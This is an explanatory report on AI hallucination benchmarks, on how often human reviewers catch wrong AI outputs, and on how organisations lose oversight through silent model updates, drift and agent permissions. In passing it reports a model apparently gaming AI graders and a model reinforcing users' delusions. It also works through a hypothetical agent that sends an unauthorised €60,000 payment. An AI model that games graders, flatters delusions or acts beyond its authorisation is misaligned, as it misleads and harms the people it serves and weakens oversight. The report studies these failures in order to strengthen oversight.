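The table shows how many answers each of three models got wrong, calculated from the October results.

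| Model | Correct, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |

The two columns of wrong answers are calculated from the published figures and exclude partially correct answers. The 65% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is also calculated, from its net score of 48 (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones). Opus answers the most questions correctly of the three, but about a fifth of its answers are wrong, compared with about one in 14 for Carbon.

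The best choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Carbon ranks first on the net score, which counts a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a right one is good. If a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good, Argon overtakes Carbon, even though it gives fewer right answers. A wrong answer surely does that much harm when it concerns a drug dose or a filing deadline, but perhaps not when it appears in a first list of cases that a lawyer will read anyway.

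None of these figures is an error rate for ordinary use. Artificial Analysis chose questions that leading models find hard, and a model with a search tool could look up many of the answers. The figures also depend on the question set. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon's hallucination rate was 15% in September, on the older questions. Comparing models on the same test is more informative than any single percentage.

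### Tests of legal and financial work

The best-known figures for legal research are now mainly of historical interest. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a real source that did not support its claim.

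A newer test, LAB-AA, uses 120 legal assignments that the legal AI company Harvey developed, such as reviewing a commercial lease. A model earns full credit only if its work meets every requirement and contains no material claim unsupported by the source documents. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* reports that Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its own legal search index, earned full credit on 20.8% of the assignments, compared with 15.0% for the ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra and 13.1% for the best competitor.

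Astra for Law fell short on 95 assignments, but rarely because of hallucination. It averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per assignment, or about four in the whole test, so at least 90 of those failures must have come from requirements it missed or met badly. Claude Opus 5.5 had the fewest hallucinations of any competitor, averaging 0.59 per assignment, or about 71 in all. OpenAI sells Astra for Law and chose which results to publish, but Artificial Analysis did the counting.

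OpenAI also reports that 53.8% of Astra for Law's research answers passed every check on Legal Research Bench, a test from the evaluation company Vals AI that is closer to what the Stanford team did. Less than two months earlier, the figure was about 46%. Nearly half the answers still had some defect, but an answer can fail a check without containing a hallucination, so the result doesn't show how far the hallucination rate has fallen since 2024.

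These pass rates contrast with Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, where the top model had 88.56% accuracy on 1 October 2026. LegalBench scores short, separate reasoning tasks, whereas a whole assignment gives a model many chances to make a mistake. The effect appears in GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, which has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents, or about 13 each. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the best model met all the criteria on 33.2% of tasks. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would do about as well, and most of its work would contain a flaw.

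Artificial Analysis tests financial analysis with AA-AnalystAgent, which uses real spreadsheets and reports. One question asks for California's Medicaid spending on medical transport. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts.

That figure is consistent with a single-attempt accuracy anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%. The low end applies if the model failed the remaining questions on every attempt, and the high end if it got each of them right on four attempts out of five. A finance analyst can spot varying answers by running the question again, but if the model makes the same mistake every time, repetition only makes the wrong figure look more trustworthy.

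A model's overall ranking is a poor guide to its performance in one field. Artificial Analysis places Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra on its general capability index, but OpenAI says that Astra passed LAB-AA at more than twice Fable's rate, according to IBTimes UK. This may be only because the tests cover different work. The blogger thezvi suggests another possible reason in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He thinks Astra is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. A buyer can guard against both problems by having its own staff grade the model's answers on a sample of its own cases.

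### Whether better models make the hazard smaller

Over the past year, better models have made fewer factual errors. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, so GPT-5 answered about half of all the questions wrongly. By September 2026, on the test as it stood before its October revision, GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%, so it answered about 19% wrongly. Much of the gain came late and from less guessing, since Artificial Analysis (2026) found a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-6 Astra's immediate predecessor.

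The improvement is not steady, because a model can answer more questions correctly without guessing less often when it lacks the answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous most accurate model by 14 points while hallucination rates stayed high. On the revised test, OpenAI's rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra in October to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Google's Carbon answers more questions correctly than Argon but also gives wrong answers to about twice as many. An organisation that upgrades to a more capable model can therefore receive more wrong answers.

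There is also some evidence that the remaining errors are harder to spot. Astra for Law rarely fails an assignment because of a false claim, so a lawyer who checks every citation will usually find nothing wrong. To notice what is missing, the lawyer has to know what should have been there, which may mean reading the file that the tool was supposed to save them from reading. Ethan Mollick had a similar impression of Claude Fable 5.2, writing in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, in his newsletter One Useful Thing, that the model's gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. That is one experienced user's opinion, but it is consistent with the LAB-AA results.

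There is weaker evidence that people rely on AI more as its outputs improve. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that people stop checking a tool that is usually right, but they do not measure the effect. Engadget reports that Canadian court cases involving fabricated citations rose about twelvefold from 2024 to 2025, while models improved. But more people were also using the models, and courts were looking harder for fabrications, so the increase cannot show that any individual lawyer checked less.

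A better model may still reduce harm even if reviewers relax, but complacency is most dangerous where review used to work well. Take the lender with 100,000 decisions a year, a 2% error rate and reviewers who miss 40% of the errors, so that 800 get through. A model with a 0.4% error rate would make only 400 errors, so the lender would be better off even if its reviewers stopped checking. But if the reviewers had originally missed only 10% of the errors, 200 would have got through, and using the better model with no checking would double that number to 400.

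People can also start relying on AI for more decisions. A lender that trusts the better model enough to use it for five times as many decisions is back to 2,000 errors a year. Whether that is worse than before depends on how many mistakes its loan officers were making on those extra decisions, which few lenders will have measured.

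## Whether human reviewers catch wrong outputs

In the lender example, reviewers were assumed to catch 60% of wrong outputs. In experiments, doctors, caseworkers and bank staff have done much better and much worse than that, depending on who they are, what evidence they have and how the system presents its answer.

### What a reviewer needs

A loan officer who reviews forty files in an eight-hour day has twelve minutes for each. If a proper check takes twenty minutes, the officer has to skip something, and checking a score that looks normal is the easiest step to skip. Time pressure may also make mistakes larger. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue with AI support. They gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but they ended up further from the true value when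 rushed.

Extra time helps only if the officer has independent information. Bank statements can show that a debt belongs to someone else, but an AI summary of the same faulty credit file will repeat the mistake. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to an output as it becomes harder to verify.

Competent reviewers catch far more wrong outputs, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut inexperienced readers' accuracy from 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy from 82% to 46%.

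A reviewer who spots an error also needs the authority to act on it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues interviewed 13 recruitment and banking professionals for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer, showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI recommendation.

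Finally, the reviewer needs a reason to doubt each file. At a 2% error rate, the loan officer's forty daily files contain fewer than one error on average. At 0.4%, an error appears about every six working days, so on most days careful checking finds nothing. Finding errors so rarely encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, that attributes the bias to how people allocate attention. On that account, a busy reviewer neglects whatever seems least likely to need attention.

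The way a chatbot is presented can also affect whether people doubt its advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested differently framed chatbots on community health workers known as ASHAs. In clear-cut scenarios, the workers trusted 90% of the wrong advice from "ASHA-Friend-Bot". They trusted only 9% of the wrong advice from "Health-Dept-Bot", but about 90% of its correct advice. The estimates are imprecise, but the gap is very large for a change of framing.

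### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately.

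Article 26 also requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For credit scoring, both sets of duties start in December 2027. Neither article sets how long a reviewer should have for each case or what share of errors they should catch. A lender could therefore train its staff and give them an override button without finding out whether they use it at the right times.

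### Experiments with professionals

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The average combines two opposite results. People and AI together beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task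 also know better when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers will add less as models become better than them at the task, at least when both judge the same evidence.

Later studies test more directly what happens when the advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. After adjustment, their diagnostic reasoning scored 14 percentage points lower than that of the group with unaltered advice. If the errors didn't affect scores in the other three cases, they lowered scores in the affected cases by about 28 points. Awareness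 of automation bias, which Article 14 calls for, evidently wasn't enough to protect the physicians from these errors.

Caseworkers in one study accepted wrong suggestions and rejected correct ones. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps. The 31 who worked alone averaged 49%. The others saw a suggested answer to each question, and the researchers varied how many suggestions were wrong. Suggestions that were at least 96% accurate raised the average to 76%. But on easy questions, which the caseworkers could mostly answer unaided, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. On hard questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct still scored only 65%, so they must have rejected about a third of the right answers. If a lender only tells its reviewers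 to be more sceptical, they may reject more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones.

Discrimination is harder to catch because no single choice has to look wrong. In an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some decided alone, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Participants who decided alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men.

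Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The advice had a modest influence, but it was enough to reverse the direction of the bias. Participants had a motive to follow it, because their pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed and the discriminatory model was the more accurate of the two in testing. A bank that rewards staff for low default rates could easily create the same conflict between pay and fairness.

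People may follow biased advice much more closely in other settings. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI. TechRepublic reported the main result in its headline, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, but the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes the participants only as people.

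*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the most encouraging result, from a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in only 12 did the pathologist adopt a wrong prediction in a way that counted as harm. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108, since they may have got some of those cases wrong independently of the AI. Still, wrong predictions seldom misled them, even though the AI's errors were rare enough that they could have become complacent. Their ability to examine the tissue themselves can't fully explain this, because the radiologists could see the mammograms too.

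### Working out a detection rate

None of these results is a detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch before they cause harm, but one study published enough detail to calculate one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that retrieves and cites medical texts, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

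The study reports that physicians resisted wrong advice 65% of the time, but this covers only cases in which their own first answer was right. There were 48 of these, and they kept the right answer in 31. The published counts imply another 44 cases in which the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong. Not one of those ended with a right answer, because all 110 corrections in the study came from physicians adopting correct advice. Therefore:

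detection rate = 31 ÷ (48 + 44) = 34%

Some physicians in the 44 cases may have realised that CORA was wrong but chosen another wrong option, so the figure counts the errors they corrected, not all the errors they suspected. At that correction rate, the lender's reviewers would let through about 1,320 of 2,000 errors instead of 800. They would also catch mainly the errors they would not have made themselves, which seriously limits how well junior staff can check an expert system.

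Physicians were more likely to abandon a right answer when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong one. They kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. A citation can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and physicians may see it and not check whether it does. The groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign citation quality at random, so the association may partly reflect that some wrong answers were more plausible than others.

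The 34% does not transfer directly to loan files or legal briefs, so a lender would have to measure how often its own reviewers catch wrong outputs. The study probably raised detection by requiring physicians to commit to an answer before seeing CORA's and to judge every source. Wrong answers also came up in about one question out of eight, far more often than the lender's reviewers would see them, which probably raised detection too. Having no patient to examine and being told not to consult colleagues or textbooks probably lowered it.

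### Does human oversight legitimise faulty systems?

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that such weaknesses undermine regulation that relies on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot do the supervising the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies therefore make controversial algorithms acceptable without improving them, because an agency can answer critics by promising that a person will check each decision. When the system causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who approved the output.

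Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of human review works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the system. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which can now usually assume its reviewers are effective until a scandal shows otherwise.

The experiments support the first part of the argument only in some settings, since it fits the results for the Pakistani physicians well but not those for the lung pathologists. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from the medical AI system AMIE. The trial found that cardiologists working with AMIE usually identified these hallucinations and made fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% includes only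 hallucinations that the cardiologists reported, so it may leave out ones they never noticed.

Experiments on individual reviewers cannot settle the claim about legitimacy, because it is a claim about politics. Still, a promise of review plausibly makes a weak system easier to approve. An agency could answer the objection by publishing the share of wrong outputs its reviewers catch, but an agency that has never measured this can only promise that outputs will be reviewed.

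The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* accepts much of the evidence but proposes testing oversight rather than abandoning it. It points out that UK child welfare experts have corrected wrong algorithmic advice and that drivers have stepped in when an autonomous car was heading into danger. It also reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The proposal is close to Green's demand for evidence, and the remaining disagreement is largely about whether an agency whose reviewers pass the test should still need public approval.

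In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, Michael Santoro, a professor of business ethics, argues that late human intervention is too slow and inconsistent, and that designers should instead prevent errors through better data and clearer objectives. Santoro supports this with examples rather than data. Prevention makes sense for faults a designer can foresee, but someone still has to notice unforeseen ones, such as a supplier changing a data field without notice.

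### What raises detection

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they have a poor record. They come from the same system that made the error, so they are not independent information. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the damage from giving clinicians systematically biased recommendations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers either.

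Explanations may work better when people find out afterwards whether the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the Vaccaro meta-analysis. When participants got explanations but no feedback on outcomes, human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When participants got both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better, by 0.3, but that estimate is uncertain enough to include no effect. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave any feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. In lending, feedback is also slow, and reviewers never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

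Better evidence supports warnings about the specific case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomized 72 AI-trained physicians, who each evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three of them. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light that the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which part of the warning helped. If all the models share a mistake, the light may turn green on a wrong answer, and the reviewer will then be more confident in it.

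Software can check legal citations in a similar way. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into excerpts from legal briefs and tested how well AI systems found them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, a higher share than most of the human reviewers above found, though on a different task. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, was 55.0%, implying that only about 41% of its flags were correct. A lawyer using such a checker would still have to look up each flagged citation, and might start dismissing flags after many false alarms.

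Requiring reviewers to form their own judgement first is sensible but not sufficient. The dermatologists did that and still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers. *AI Consilium* also reports a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians improved whether they used the AI for a first or a second opinion, so the order may matter less than expected. An independent first answer also leaves a record. A lender that stores the officer's view before and after the score appears can count how often the score changed a decision, and later check which view was right.

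Planting known errors in the files gives reviewers the quick feedback that lending normally lacks. Airport security staff already get this feedback from software that inserts images of fictional weapons into their X-ray scans. A lender could mix 100 files with known errors into the year's work and intercept them before any refusal reached an applicant. If reviewers caught 60, their detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. The planted files would also make errors less rare and give reviewers a reason to keep looking. However, the estimate may not hold for other kinds of error, since reviewers who notice an obviously missing income might still miss a subtle bias.

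Sampling finds errors that nobody thought to seed. A second officer re-examines a random set of finished files without seeing the score or the first officer's decision. In the lender example, 0.8% of decisions are still wrong after review, so a monthly sample of 200 files would contain one or two errors. If an update raised the model's error rate to 10% and reviewers still missed 40% of the errors, the sample would contain about eight. The second officer would miss some of them, and most wrongly refused applicants would not be in the sample, but the increase would probably be visible within a month or two.

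## How organisations lose oversight of a system's behaviour

Sampling finished files can expose a faulty update only if the lender knows which systems to sample, and it prevents harm only if somebody can then correct or stop the system. Organisations lose these abilities in ordinary ways, such as when nobody registers a chatbot or a contract lets a supplier change a model overnight. AI agents can also take actions that nobody authorised.

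### Unlisted systems and owners without authority

Suppose a loan officer pastes applicants' bank statements into a chatbot on a personal account and asks whether their income looks stable. The lender has not tested the chatbot for this purpose, cannot see its answers and will not learn when its supplier changes it. If the chatbot treats irregular income as a bad sign, the lender will refuse more self-employed applicants and record these refusals as the officer's judgement. The lender may discover that the officer used a chatbot only from an expense claim, a network log or an applicant's complaint.

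Unlisted use of AI seems to be common. In a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives published in June (IBM, 2026), 70% said that teams deploy technology faster than the IT department can track. The full report, the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), adds that more than two-thirds said business units bypass IT to adopt AI. A third of European organisations do not require staff to disclose their use of AI, according to a poll described in Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down*. A disclosure rule would help, but staff who expect to lose a useful tool have a reason not to disclose it.

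An organisation can also list a system but name an owner who has no power over it. Two-thirds of the executives in IBM's survey said they are accountable for AI systems they do not fully control. At the lender, the chief technology officer may answer to the board for the credit model, while the head of lending sets its cutoff and a supplier decides when to update it. If refusals rise sharply, the technology officer can see the problem but can only ask others to fix it. The sign of this failure is a fault that continues while several people who know about it pass warnings to one another.

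The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret because few executives fully control anything they are responsible for. It would be more informative if IBM had asked the same question about payroll software for comparison. IBM also sells AI, cloud services and consulting, so it benefits when executives worry about control.

### When a supplier changes the model

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run an AI Consortium with members from banks, technology companies and universities. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members' concern that financial firms have limited information about the design, performance changes and update schedules of suppliers' models. Members also said that firms may have little control over updates, which come "often at short notice". Many firms rely on the same few suppliers, so one update could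 cause errors at many of these firms at once.

According to the Bank of England's June minutes, members recommended testing both the whole system and its parts, because one model can change while the others stay the same. These are the members' views, not the regulators' policy, and the minutes include no figures on how often updates cause problems.

A customer may not know that a supplier has changed a system. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their models. Only two published a list showing which version each general model name currently points to, and none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety tests. Customers who used the name "deepseek-chat" received ten successive releases over nineteen months. A supplier can also alter a system's behaviour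 without changing the model itself, by editing the system's standing instructions, its safety filters or the rules that route requests between models.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's behaviour changed greatly within two months while its name stayed the same. The paper compared two rounds of simulated conversations between OpenAI's "gpt-5-chat-latest" and users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025 the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts, and customers could tell from the word "latest" that the model would change. The change was an improvement, but a customer that had tested the model only in August would have misjudged it by October.

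One changed answer is weak evidence that a model has changed, because the same model can answer the same request differently from run to run. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and one that failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that the model was changed without notice, but random variation could have produced the same result. A customer has to repeat the same requests many times to tell the two apart.

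### What changes between versions

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave early evidence of shifting behaviour in a 2023 study of GPT-4, a model now long out of date. Recent measurements are more useful to a lender because several concern scores and cutoffs.

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) asked successive models to review the same conference papers with the same prompt. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of the main sample as worth accepting, while Opus 5.5, released in September, rated 12% as worth accepting. Human reviewers gave such ratings in 31% of their reviews. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share fell by 52 percentage points between the two versions. Variation between runs cannot explain the gap, because only one paper's verdict changed when Guo ran each version a second time on the main sample. The gap grew slightly when Guo told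 both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers.

Opus 5.5's individual criticisms were about as accurate as those of the older Opus 4.6. Another model checked the weaknesses each version listed and found support in the paper for 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's. But Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, while Opus 4.6 listed 12. Although the two versions reached opposite verdicts on most of the papers, an organisation that only checked whether each criticism was true would have noticed little difference between them.

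Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, explain why a new version can need different repairs. They describe a score as:

score = g(w·z + b)

The model assesses an item on several criteria (z), weights each assessment (w), raises or lowers every total by a constant (b), and converts the total into a score with the function g. An update can change w, b or g, and each change has different consequences for a lender that approves everyone above a fixed cutoff.

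| What changes | What the lender would see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The constant (b) | The refusal rate moves, but applicants keep their order | Adjust the cutoff |
| The weights (w) | The refusal rate may stay the same while the lender refuses different people | Score the applicants again |
| The conversion (g) flattens | Most applicants get the same score | Keep the new version out of use |

A lender that watches only its refusal rate could easily miss a change in its model's weights. Zhang and Yang had three pairs of old and new models score research proposals and compared the top 30% under each version. Between 37% and 59% of the selection changed. If a lender that approves the best 30 of 100 applicants saw a 37% change, about 11 of the approved applicants would be different, but its approval rate would still be 30%.

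The conversion failed in the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote comments specific to each one. A manager who read a few of its reports would probably have found them normal. An organisation also cannot assume that new versions are always stricter. One of the other new models was more lenient than its predecessor. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five updates it examined changed how severely models marked essays, in no consistent direction.

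A model's average score can also rise while it gets worse at some tasks. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three OpenAI models 900 test questions, 50 times each. The average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 percentage points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but the newer model did reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions. In the next version, GPT-5.6 Sol, the average fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but hardly at all when the scoring tolerated small differences in format. Those differences might not matter to a person, but a program that expects an applicant's income in a fixed position could read it as blank.

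Where the supplier allows it, a lender can stay on one version and test the next one on past cases before switching. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 model calls to identify what kind of change has occurred, which costs very little compared with a year of faulty scores. But staying on one version only postpones the problem. Xu and Wu point out that suppliers eventually retire old versions, and customers must then move to a new one or lose access.

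### Drift and wider use

A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. Suppose a credit model was trained on borrowers from a period of steady employment, and a local industry then closes. Applicants it gives a 6% chance of default may now default 9% of the time. The lender no longer knows how much risk a given score represents, although the software works exactly as before.

Lenders are slow to detect drift if they rely on repayments. According to the IBM Institute for Business Value, AI models have an average useful life of about 14 months. If a credit model lasted that long and the lender needed a year of repayments to judge it, the lender would get the first full results about two months before replacing the model. The lender can look for earlier signs, such as missed first payments or a rising share of applicants from the affected industry. A change in who applies is a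 reason to check the forecasts, though it does not prove them wrong.

Members of the AI Consortium said in June that correlated errors may spread gradually across firms and become apparent only when someone compares the firms. A lender whose defaults rise slowly may blame the economy until it sees that lenders using other models are doing better.

Oversight also weakens when people use a system for something the organisation never tested. Loan officers with an approved tool for summarising applications may start asking it which applicants to refuse. The lender's inventory still lists a summarising tool, and the tests did not cover refusals. The lender would discover the new use only by reading the officers' questions to the tool.

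Good results on one task may not carry over to the next. The Mistral model that gave nearly every research proposal the same score could still tell good software code from bad, and rewording the request partly restored its range of scores on the proposals. A model's behaviour can also depend on how people access it. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from ChatGPT-4o through its programming interface as through the ordinary chat window. A lender that tests a model through the programming interface may therefore learn little about how it behaves in the app its staff use.

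### Agents and unauthorised actions

An organisation that uses an AI agent also has to know what the agent can do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists excessive access to tools as one cause of incidents, because an attacker who hijacks an agent gains whatever access it has. The paper also cites a case with no attacker, in which an agent with remote access to its user's computer made unintended changes and left the machine unusable.

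Suppose the lender disputes its data supplier's €60,000 invoice after a faulty update, and the finance director emails a colleague to withhold payment. The lender has an agent that matches invoices to contracts and drafts payments for a person to approve, but the agent uses a former clerk's login, which can also send payments. On the due date, the agent correctly reports that the invoice is genuine, the amount matches the contract, payment is due and the account holds enough money. It then sends the €60,000, and the lender loses its main way to put pressure on the supplier.

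This agent would have got a perfect score on a test of output accuracy. The lender could have prevented the payment by giving the agent a login that could only create drafts.

A more accurate agent would make fewer bad payments, but its login would still let it empty the lender's account. The payment in this case can reasonably be described as resting on a false judgement that the lender wanted to pay, and a better agent would have asked first. But if there had been no dispute, the same payment would have been correct and harmless, though still unauthorised, and the lender would have had no reason to notice how much access the agent had.

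Permissions also limit the size of a loss. An agent that wrongly sends sixty €500 payments an hour will send €15,000 if someone stops it after half an hour and €120,000 if someone stops it after four hours. A daily limit of €10,000 would cap the loss even if nobody were watching. In June, members of the AI Consortium discussed "execution boundaries", which separate a model's reasoning from the actions that ordinary software carries out. At the lender, that software could refuse any payment above the limit, whatever reason the agent gave.

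The organisations in IBM's survey had an average of 54 agent incidents in the previous year. IBM defines an incident as an unintended or harmful occurrence that required human correction, so the count can include mistakes that hurt nobody. The executives expected their organisations to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than at the time of the survey. The organisations therefore had about 1,200 agents when surveyed, and roughly one incident a year for every 22 agents.

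About nine of the 54 incidents (17%) were high severity, meaning they took more than four hours to contain. This measures disruption to the organisation, not harm to other people. The €60,000 payment might count as minor if staff blocked the agent's login within ten minutes, even though the money would be gone. IBM lists the effects as data exposure or security breaches (37%), cascading system failures (33%), compliance issues (17%) and damaged trust (13%). Any of these could begin with a wrong output or with an accurate agent that had too much access, so the figures do not show which hazard caused more of them.

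### Missing records and untested shutdowns

After a failure, an organisation has to find out what happened and whom else it affected. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs of an agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about its tools. They give the example of a customer service agent that normally looks up a customer's past orders but offers generic advice when a request limit blocks the lookup. Investigators would need a log of failed lookups to see why the advice had become worse, because the replies alone would not show the cause.

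The log also needs to include the exact model version. A lender that recorded only "deepseek-chat" beside each decision could not tell which of the ten releases had produced a faulty recommendation. If one release were defective, the lender would have to review nineteen months of decisions or guess which ones were affected. *Compare the Cloud* reports that 42% of the European respondents were confident they could investigate a serious AI failure and explain it to their leadership or regulators, and only 11% were completely confident.

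In a worldwide poll of more than 3,400 people by ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and related fields, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident (ISACA, 2026). Only 12% said that their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems, according to ISACA's later discussion of the poll. The 56% is not the share of organisations that are unable to stop a system, because some respondents who did not know may work with an engineer who does, although that engineer may not be the person who first notices a problem at night.

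Stopping a system can itself cause harm. In February, members of the AI Consortium gave the example of a kill switch that shuts down a faulty system but also blocks payments across the financial system. A lender that hurriedly replaces its credit model with another supplier's is making the kind of untested change that could move its approval rate by 50 points.

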